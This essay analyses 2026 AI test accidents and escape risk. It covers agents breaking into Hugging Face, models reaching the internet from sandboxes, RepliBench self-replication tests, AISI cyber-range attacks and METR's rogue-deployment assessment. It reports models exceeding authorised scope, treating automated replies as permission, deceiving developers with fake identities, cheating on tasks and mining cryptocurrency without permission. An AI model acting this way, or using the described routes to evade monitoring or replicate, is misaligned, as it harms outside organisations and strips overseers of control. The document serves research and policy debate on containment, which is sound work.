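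A finding of no evidence is also only as reliable as the search behind it. Anthropic had the transcripts of its April incidents for about three months before it searched them, and it then found the incidents within two days. Other developers may hold similar records that nobody has searched. Under-reporting hides laboratory infections in a similar way, but a laboratory worker who falls ill has symptoms that can reveal the infection.

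METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to find out what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations or at least review them. The Decoder also reports that METR has already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

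## Experiments on how far an AI system could reach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's computers. To escape its developer's control, an AI system would have to copy itself to other machines and keep running there. To do harm worldwide, it would also need access to many networks, and money or computing power. Researchers test these abilities separately, mostly in simulations. By December 2026 the best models were taking over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed attempt. There is much weaker evidence that a model could keep copies of itself running while people tried to remove them, and part of that evidence is more than a year old.

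### Copying itself and staying in operation

*RepliBench*, a paper from the British institute AISI, lists four abilities a model would need to replicate itself: obtaining its own weights, setting up a working copy on a new machine, getting the money or computing power to run the copy, and keeping access to the machine without coming back under human control. AISI wrote 20 groups of tasks that test parts of this process separately. In one group, the model signs up for an account with a simulated cloud provider. In another, it sets up a copy of itself on a test network, and the copy then has to do the same.

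AISI tested seven frontier models on the tasks and reported the results in the second quarter of 2025. The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and it did so on the hardest versions of the tasks in nine groups. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts at a task has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

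All seven models failed to fool a simple identity check like those banks use before opening an account. AISI expected later models to do much better at this because image generators were improving. The models also struggled to set up copies that ran reliably and to get weights past realistic security.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 groups over time. AISI normally ran each task ten times per model. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to them.

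An average of 60% could mean that a model succeeds at each task 60% of the time, or that it always succeeds at some tasks and never at others. In the second case, the model could not replicate at all if one of the tasks it always fails is essential.

AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. The tests simplify each action and often use imitations of outside services. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself or would try to, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. A low score is more informative, because a model that fails at the individual actions probably cannot complete the whole sequence. As scores rise, there is therefore less reason to think that a model is too weak to do serious harm.

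RepliBench also doesn't measure how many copies each copy would make before somebody removed it. Whether the copies multiplied or died out would depend on that number, as it does with an escaped virus.

### Attacking company networks

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model attacks from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in.

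| Results published (2026) | Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
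| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the full attack in two of ten attempts in an earlier round.

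Ten attempts are too few to rank these models with confidence. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so luck could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because the earlier one never completed it. Cooling Tower includes industrial control equipment, and an attack on such equipment can injure people. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its attempts don't show what it could do with the equipment.

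Neither range had defenders or any penalty for setting off an alarm, which made both easier to attack. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. However, the models were still making progress when they reached AISI's limit on how much text they could process in each attempt.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with much stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The prediction had proved wrong by 1 December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the simulated research department in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an infrastructure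 fault cut its twelfth attempt short. Twelve successes in 12 attempts rule out, at the 95% confidence level, a true success rate below about 78% in the same conditions.

The conditions still favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. Automated security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Unlike most company networks, this one was small and used no cloud services. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

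The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Badly protected organisations matter most in a widespread attack, because an attacker that doesn't care whom it harms can skip the rest.

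Models can also find weaknesses in real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Every cyber range result comes from an attack on one network at a time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A thousand attacks at that price would cost $168,000, so the running cost alone would not prevent a large campaign. But organisations under attack can warn each other, and a software company can send all its customers a fix. The ranges do not measure how quickly that would happen.

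### Obtaining money and computing power

In the RepliBench tests, models were already good at renting computers from cloud companies and sending cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. Earning money from real people seems harder. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from a career advice organisation, mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days online to make as much money as possible, and made nothing in any of four runs.

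Four failures are limited evidence that a model cannot make money, since one with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would fail all four about 6% of the time. A model can also get computing power without earning money, as OpenAI's agents did when they took over a customer's workspace at Modal.

A copied frontier model would still need specialised hardware, which limits where it could run. These machines are expensive, so their owners have good reason to notice if somebody else is using them. A smaller model could run in many more places, though it would probably be less capable.

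### Why abilities in sequence are harder than abilities alone

A model that does well on each separate test may still fail when it has to do everything in order. If the steps are independent and each has to work the first time, the chance of completing all of them is the product of the separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If five independent steps each succeed 80% of the time, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% per step, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

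Small improvements in a model's success rate per step matter more in longer sequences. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to complete three attacks in ten, and slightly over 98% to complete six in ten. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of complete attacks, so slow progress on separate tasks can look sudden on the whole sequence.

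Retries change the result even more. If the model can try each step twice, a step with an 80% chance of success per try fails only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The chance of completing all five steps rises from 33% to about 82% (0.96⁵).

A real defender can make retries costly. If each failed try has a chance d of exposing the model and ending the attempt, and the model otherwise keeps trying, its chance of getting past a step is

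p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p = 0.8 and d = 0.5, the chance of success is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 89%, per step and 55% for all five. Without a defender, d is zero, and a model with unlimited time eventually succeeds every time if success is possible.

| Five steps | 80% per step | 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
| One try at each step | 33% | 77% |
| Two tries at each step | 82% | 99% |
| Unlimited tries, but half of failures end the attempt | 55% | 88% |
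| One try, and all steps succeed or fail together | 80% | 95% |

The last row shows the effect of correlation. Steps are correlated if success at one makes success at the others more likely, for example because the same weakness occurs throughout a network. In the extreme case, a model that gets past the first step gets past all of them.

When success at one step is correlated with success at the others, a single attempt is more likely to succeed, but repeated attempts help less. Suppose each step always succeeds on half of all networks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half, for an average of 80%. The chance of completing five steps on a randomly chosen network is then 54%, because the model always succeeds on the easy half and succeeds 8% of the time on the hard half. Ten attempts on the same network raise the chance of at least one complete success to 78%. If each step instead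 had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance would be 33% for one attempt and 98% for ten.

This is somewhat reassuring for a defender who has to protect one hard network, but not for people worried about how far a model could reach, because a model that moves on to other targets will find the easy ones. Even a low success rate can cause an accident if thousands of agents are running, as they were at OpenAI in July.

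### METR's assessment of four AI companies

An AI agent trying to stay hidden inside a company would have to complete a long series of steps with few chances to retry. In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied whether AI agents could do this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, including how they used those models in their own work. One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents.

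METR looked for what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small one. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. They made obvious mistakes when they tried to hide what they were doing, and the best internal models at Anthropic could hardly distinguish good strategies from bad ones when METR's researcher showed them both. As 80,000 Hours explains, an agent trying to survive for weeks would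 have to make a long series of decisions without a serious mistake, and its activity would leave traces in several kinds of company records.

METR's conclusion is better evidence than the simulations about whether an AI system could keep operating, because it accounts for real companies' monitoring. But it assumes that the company is looking. OpenAI did not investigate until days after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the intrusion is compatible with METR's conclusion. It does show that agents may not need much stealth if a company is slow to investigate.

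The assessment also covers models from early 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months and planned to repeat the study later in the year.

### Being able to attack and actually doing it

In the cyber ranges, AISI told the models to attack. An accident depends on what a model does without such an instruction, which AISI tested in a study published in September 2026. It simulated a security exercise in which only some targets were allowed, and watched whether models attacked any others. It looked especially for supply-chain attacks, which put malicious code into software that other people install.

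GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article does not give the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference could be due to chance. The test used an entirely simulated internet, so nobody outside it was at risk, unlike in AISI's July exercise.

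Unclear instructions explain part of the result. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

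OpenAI, by contrast, reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct, because how often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the situations the testers choose. The rate of completed attacks also depends on both willingness and skill. GPT-6 Astra is more skilled at hacking, so it would complete more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol even if both started the same number. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found a higher rate of unsanctioned activity in general, including the use of fake identities to deceive developers. A developer that relies on its own average across many situations could miss a serious failure in one of them.

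AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently. It is unclear whether this makes the measured capabilities too low or too high. Some models in the RepliBench tests noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, which would make them look less capable than they are. But a model may also attack more freely because it thinks nobody can be hurt, as Claude Mythos 5 did on the real internet. Models can also deliberately do badly on a test when told to, although AISI had seen no model do so unprompted as of its *Trends Report*.

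Cheating can also distort the measurements. METR (2026) estimates the length of task, in human working hours, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. That difference is far larger than an ordinary statistical error, though METR considers its tasks unreliable at the higher figure.

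The effect of safeguards is another large unknown. AISI switched off OpenAI's protections against hacking for both the September simulation and Zero Energy, so the results do not show what customers could get the released models to do. The results are more relevant to tests during development, where containment depends on the sandbox and the company's monitoring. METR needed confidential access to judge that monitoring.

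None of this shows a model trying to spread as an end in itself. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to complete the task or appear to complete it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. This makes a lasting escape less likely, since an agent that acts only to get credit for a task has little reason to continue once it ends. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours points out, however, that an agent that runs short of computing power may take more in order to finish its task.

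## Arguments over whether one AI system could do worldwide harm before release

People who accept the same test results still disagree about whether one AI system could do worldwide harm before its release. Such a disaster would require a single system to meet five conditions. The 2026 incidents are good evidence for two of them, that a model under test can get onto the internet and that its developer may not notice. There is much less evidence that a model would act in a way that does severe damage in many countries. The case for expecting only local accidents is also incomplete, because its best arguments concern products that people have chosen to use.

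### Why accidents might stay local

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a country that fails to regulate the use of AI would suffer the resulting accidents "primarily locally". That would give governments an incentive to be careful, so Narayanan and Kapoor saw no obvious reason for them to compete by lowering safety standards.

They compare AI with nuclear power. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and a public backlash held the stations back in many countries. Chernobyl complicates the comparison because it contaminated farms more than 2,000 kilometres away. But it also supports the idea that accidents make people more careful, even abroad. In 1987 Italians voted in referendums that led their government to close its nuclear power stations.

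Companies can face similar pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped end Uber's self-driving business and put its rival Cruise behind the more cautious Waymo. They acknowledge that such pressure works only if people can trace the harm to a product, which is fairly easy after a car crash and very hard with social media.

Organisations also try out a system in minor roles before they trust it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get a more important job. But another example in their essay shows that early tests can mislead. A tool from the American software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds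 of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

The remaining protection is in the systems that an AI would have to attack. Email filters and secure browsers can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on the model to refuse, because a persuasive email can serve marketing or fraud and the model often has no information about which. They developed this argument for deliberate misuse, but they expect the same defences to work against a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

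### What the argument covers

The passage on local accidents is about adoption, meaning a person's or organisation's decision to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI from their analysis and treated cyberattacks on other countries as misuse. They also accepted that some accidents could spread widely. For example, if one agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour might destroy data on a catastrophic scale.

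They consider an agent that escapes and copies itself, but class it as misalignment, in which a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A speculative risk can still deserve attention, as the asteroid did until then.

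Using past rocket and aircraft tests to predict where AI test accidents will do harm therefore extends Narayanan and Kapoor's view to a case that their passage on local harm doesn't cover. Some of the protections they describe are weaker while a system is still under development.

| Protection | Product in use | Model under development |
|---|---|---|
| Careless organisations bear the cost | Often, if victims can trace the harm | Outsiders may bear it without knowing who caused it |
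| Minor roles come before important ones | Usually | Not in hacking tests, which begin with a dangerous task |
| Targets defend themselves | To varying degrees | The same, but the model may lack the safeguards of a released version |

Returning to the subject in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Neither an attacker nor an agent that accidentally attacks a stranger's computer has to wait for organisations to adopt anything. By their reasoning, slow adoption gives little protection against an accident during development, and the case that harm would stay local depends mainly on how well the targets can defend themselves.

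Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect those defences to hold everywhere. Computer worms had caused billions of dollars in damage and briefly but completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, until better software and faster repairs restored it. They thought AI might upset the balance again and put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. Their essay came out two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

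### What worldwide harm would require

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still on the developer's computers. Thieves could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training. Ordinary products such as cars and toys mainly endanger the customer, so crash tests and choking tests can wait until shortly before sale.

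Only the last of these would be an accident, but theft could make an accident much harder to end. METR points out that a company can remove the danger from internal use by stopping that use. But somebody can steal a model even if nobody is running it.

METR's argument supports the claim that a model can be dangerous before release, but it doesn't establish that the danger is worldwide. For an accident with one system to do severe harm in many countries, all of the following would have to be true:

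- The model has access to outside networks or can gain it.
- It can act in many places at once.
- It can do serious damage there.
- It follows a course of action that does this damage, whether or not damage is its aim.
- The developer and the targets fail to stop it in time.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about the longer chain of events that extinction would require. Worldwide harm is a much less extreme outcome than extinction, because people could recover from it.

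Multiplying the probabilities of the five claims, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, would give the overall risk. With invented values of 90%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 30%, the result is 0.27%, or about 1 in 370. Lowering only the 10% to 1% makes it about 1 in 3,700. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how likely a model is to follow a destructive course, so nobody can know the overall risk that precisely either.

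In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) rejected such a calculation for similar reasons. No catastrophic loss of control over an AI system has happened, so there is no past rate to start from. They also think tests of models' inclinations are too immature to supply the numbers.

### Access to networks and to many targets

Developers often give their internal models access that no customer's copy would get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes systems that can read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Companies also remove safeguards from some internal models because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) adds that internal models may be able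 to reach security controls and the weights of other models. Delaney and colleagues expect this access to grow as AI does more of AI research, and *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025) raises the same concern.

Models have also gone online when their developers thought they could not. Besides the July intrusion, *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026), an AFP article in Khaleej Times, describes two cases from the spring. In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that a model had connected to an outside server without permission and was trying to mine cryptocurrency. In early April, Anthropic's Mythos model, which was supposed to be isolated for testing, emailed Sam Bowman of Anthropic that it was on the internet.

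According to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, some security experts blame the test environment more than the model and think OpenAI's agents might not have been able to break out without a vulnerability in it. They are probably right, but their point supports the claim about access, which requires only that test environments have vulnerabilities and that models can find them. *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* (Small, 2026) describes the environment as isolated but with limited internet access, so the agents may have widened an existing connection instead of creating one.

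There is less evidence that a model could get into systems whose failure would endanger people. An agent on the internet is in much the same position as a human hacker, and each hospital or power company has its own defences.

The evidence that one system could act in many places is also limited. The July agents mostly attacked a single company and depended on OpenAI's computers. The malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 reached 15 systems, though a more popular package could have reached many more. A model that ran on stolen or rented machines could act for longer, but models have so far shown only some of the skills this requires, mostly in simulations. Human thieves could copy the model themselves, in which case it would not need those skills.

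### Serious damage and a reason to do it

The disclosed incidents caused no reported injuries, but AISI's simulated attacks suggest that newer models could cause more harm, though those attacks faced no human defenders. Delaney and colleagues list biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks among the possible harms from internal models. They describe both as things people inside an AI company might do with a model, which would be misuse rather than a development accident.

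Delaney and colleagues analyse the risk by asking whether a model or an employee has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Their guide leaves out mistakes that a model makes because a task is too hard for it. This framework is too narrow for accidents, which can happen without a motive. Robert Morris, for example, disabled thousands of computers without having a motive to do so.

Motive still matters because it affects how long a model would keep going. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI testing organisation Palisade Research, told AFP that a model seeking "freedom" was almost predictable, since freedom helps it achieve whatever goal it has. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a system could seek resources or continued operation for this reason, but think whether it does depends on the system and the limits placed on it.

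Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, doubts that the agents' written reasoning reveals any such purpose. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, he suggests that the model was more likely rationalising its output afterwards with familiar themes from its training data. The instructions also explain part of the behaviour. According to Straight Arrow News, OpenAI had told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths".

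Newport's objection weakens claims about what the agents wanted, but it doesn't change what they did. It also matters for predicting a longer campaign, because a model that drifts from one action to the next could still do damage but would probably be worse at carrying out a plan over several weeks. The closest thing to a lasting campaign was in AISI's July test, where later agents used accounts an earlier one had left behind.

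### Failure to stop it in time

OpenAI took nine days to work out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Carlucci and colleagues looked for weaknesses that could cause such a delay. They used published safety policies, laws and research to describe a typical AI company that uses agents to write code. Then they examined who was responsible for controlling the agents and what information those people would receive.

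The published material describes monitoring and access controls in some detail. It names someone who may expand the agents' use before an audit, but no one with the authority to pause or restrict them. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have given someone that authority without disclosing it. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about what outsiders can check than about how well companies control their agents.

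Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough when agents act so fast. At Hugging Face, the agents took hours to gain administrator-level access, so an alert after 30 minutes would have left most of that time to stop them, provided somebody acted on it. But 30 minutes could be too long if an agent published malicious code that thousands of machines installed automatically.

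On 23 July 2026, two members of the United States Congress announced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a kill switch, according to the Khaleej Times. OpenAI could already shut down its agents, but it didn't know that they were attacking another company. A kill switch also wouldn't work on a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

Support for the five claims therefore varies widely. Incidents at several organisations back the claims about access and slow detection. Simulations back part of the claim about damage. The claim that a model would keep causing destruction across many targets rests mainly on reasoning about goals, and no incident has tested whether a capable agent could do so while its developer was looking for it.

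### What the 2026 incidents mean for the two arguments

The July intrusion shows that an AI system can reach an important organisation that never decided to use it. Hugging Face had not given OpenAI's research model any role. Narayanan and Kapoor had claimed only that organisations will not let a system make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable. The intrusion doesn't contradict that claim, but it shows that such caution does little to protect outsiders, because the agents could steal credentials without anyone authorising them to make decisions.

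Downstream defences were better at ending the attacks than at preventing them. Hugging Face and the Python package registry each stopped an attack without help from the model's developer. But the agents had already been inside Hugging Face's network for about two days, and some other victims had noticed nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, so they could fairly count Hugging Face's recovery as a success. This standard works well for stolen passwords, which a company can replace, but it is less reassuring about harm to hospital patients, some of whom might die before the hospital recovers.

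Nobody can calculate how often the defences work. The research model that Anthropic tested scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into only one company's application. This doesn't show that the defences worked more than 99.9% of the time, because scanning a machine is not the same as attacking it, and the model stopped on its own.

The defence also relied on people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, treats that prediction as already false or soon to be false. If the critique is right, a model could get past a locked system by persuading someone to open it. In AISI's test, a software maintainer refused malicious code despite pressure from several invented identities, but one refusal is weak evidence of how most people would respond.

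Hugging Face's response does support another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that limits on models can hurt defenders. The company could not use leading American models to analyse the attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration had made limits on the models' cybersecurity abilities a condition of release. The chip company Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort.

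OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a related case for continuing to train more capable models. He argues that the world will need powerful AI to protect infrastructure against rogue agents, but adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). However, a developer has to build and test such a model before anyone can use it for defence. An accident can happen during that period, while only older models are protecting the infrastructure.

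### Whether AI tests should resemble virus laboratories

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told AFP that developers should treat test environments like laboratories that contain dangerous viruses and bacteria. METR had similarly compared AI development with work on pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments require strict security before anyone puts the results to use.

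The comparison with virus research suits hacking tests quite well. A virologist may need live virus to learn how dangerous it is, and Lohn thinks AI testers should reduce a model's safeguards to learn what future systems will be able to do. Both researchers work with something more dangerous and rely on containment. In both fields, one mistake can defeat several precautions at once, as happened with the unnoticed internet connection on Irregular's test machines and the contaminated samples in Singapore.

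An AI agent is harder to contain than the comparison with a virus suggests because, unlike a virus, it can search for weaknesses in its containment. OpenAI's agents found and used a previously unknown vulnerability. Once out, an agent may be easier to stop than a virus if, like the July agents, it still depends on its developer's computers.

Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested cutting the internet connection entirely. That could work for some tests, although AISI had deliberately connected its agents so they could download tools. It would not work for most internal deployment, because a model that writes a company's software needs access to the company's systems. Biocontainment is therefore a better guide for hacking tests than for everyday use inside a company.

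Laboratories and power stations also have inspectors or regulators. Kwon and Casper point out that the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities, and that drug companies must submit trial plans to the government before testing. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose about internal models. Outsiders may see no sign that an internal model is faulty, because it has no public users to complain about it. Dan Lahav, who heads Irregular, told AFP that companies can manage the risk but that supervision gets harder as models become more capable.

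### Whether small accidents give enough warning

The Foundation for American Innovation commentary on the July intrusion argues that complex systems will fail sooner or later, and that people should welcome a failure they can understand while the damage is still small. Charles Perrow, who introduced the idea of the normal accident, thought, however, that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies because their accidents were inevitable.

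Small accidents are likely to come first if they are much more common than disasters. Suppose that there are on average 100 minor accidents for every disaster, and that both happen at random at steady rates. The chance that at least one minor accident comes before the first disaster is

100 ÷ (100 + 1) ≈ 99%

The time available to respond depends on how often accidents happen. The average wait for a disaster would be ten years with ten minor accidents a year, but about five weeks with 1,000. This calculation assumes that the ratio of minor accidents to disasters stays the same, but a more capable model could make disasters more common without any increase in minor accidents.

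A warning helps only if somebody recognises it. OpenAI had several warnings from May onwards, yet it resumed the tests that led to the intrusion. Ladish expects models to get better at hiding what they do, which would make warnings harder to see.

Public disclosure worked better than the internal warnings and led Anthropic to find the intrusions in its own records. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who directs the Georgetown centre where Lohn works, called for far more detail so that others could learn from the incident. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

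Institutions may take much longer to respond. A Foundation for American Innovation commentary cites research by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke on the network of computer emergency teams that began after the Morris worm and developed slowly between 1989 and 2005. Their main finding was that trust was the teams' hardest problem. The informal friendships that had helped stop the worm did not extend to a growing commercial internet, and agreeing on standards and accreditation took years. The commentary's author doubts that society has that much time to prepare for attacks by AI agents.

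The lesson of a small accident may also not apply to a larger one. After July, a developer could disconnect its hacking tests from the internet and still give an internal coding agent access to its most sensitive systems. Widespread but minor harm is a warning about access and detection, but it provides little information about whether a future model could do severe damage or would persist in doing it.

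### Whether delaying release adds to the danger

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against withholding a model from the public when testing shows it is dangerous, unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model. The post appeared about four months after Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally, when the public still had no access to it.

The argument assumes that companies will increasingly use AI to build more capable AI. A model with harmful goals could then pass them on to its successor while only the company's staff were using the model. By the time anyone tested the successor for release, it might be able to hide its goals or influence the decision to release it. Delaying release would also keep outside researchers and governments from learning what the newest models can do, and would concentrate the models' power in a few companies.

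The post's author is tentative and gives several reasons for doubt. Keeping a model private probably reduces misuse in the short term. Public release lets rival companies use the model to speed up their own research, which the author thinks is plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release. Delaying release could also be a first step towards slowing development.

Toner sees a benefit in some delay. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes the period before a new ability becomes widely available as an adaptation buffer, during which defenders can prepare. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a delay gives defenders time only if they can use the model or learn what it can do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April, which lets some defenders prepare. A delay during which only the developer's staff have the model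 mostly widens the gap.

Nobody knows how long the gap between internal use and release usually is. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release, while outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks. OpenAI itself may have used GPT-5 for longer. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. These cases do not establish a trend, but Delaney and colleagues expect the gap to widen if companies become reluctant to release models that could help competitors with research.

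Rules that apply only at release could encourage this. Kwon and Casper examined a proposed federal law whose requirements the government could enforce only once a company released its system externally. State laws in California and New York cover risks from internal use, but both leave important terms undefined, including what it means to use a model "extensively".

The AI Futures Notes post also raised the concern that making companies liable for harm would delay public release without affecting internal use, because internal use does no direct harm. The July intrusion, which came after the post, directly harmed another company. Liability could therefore give developers a reason to be more careful before release as well, if victims can find out whose model attacked them.
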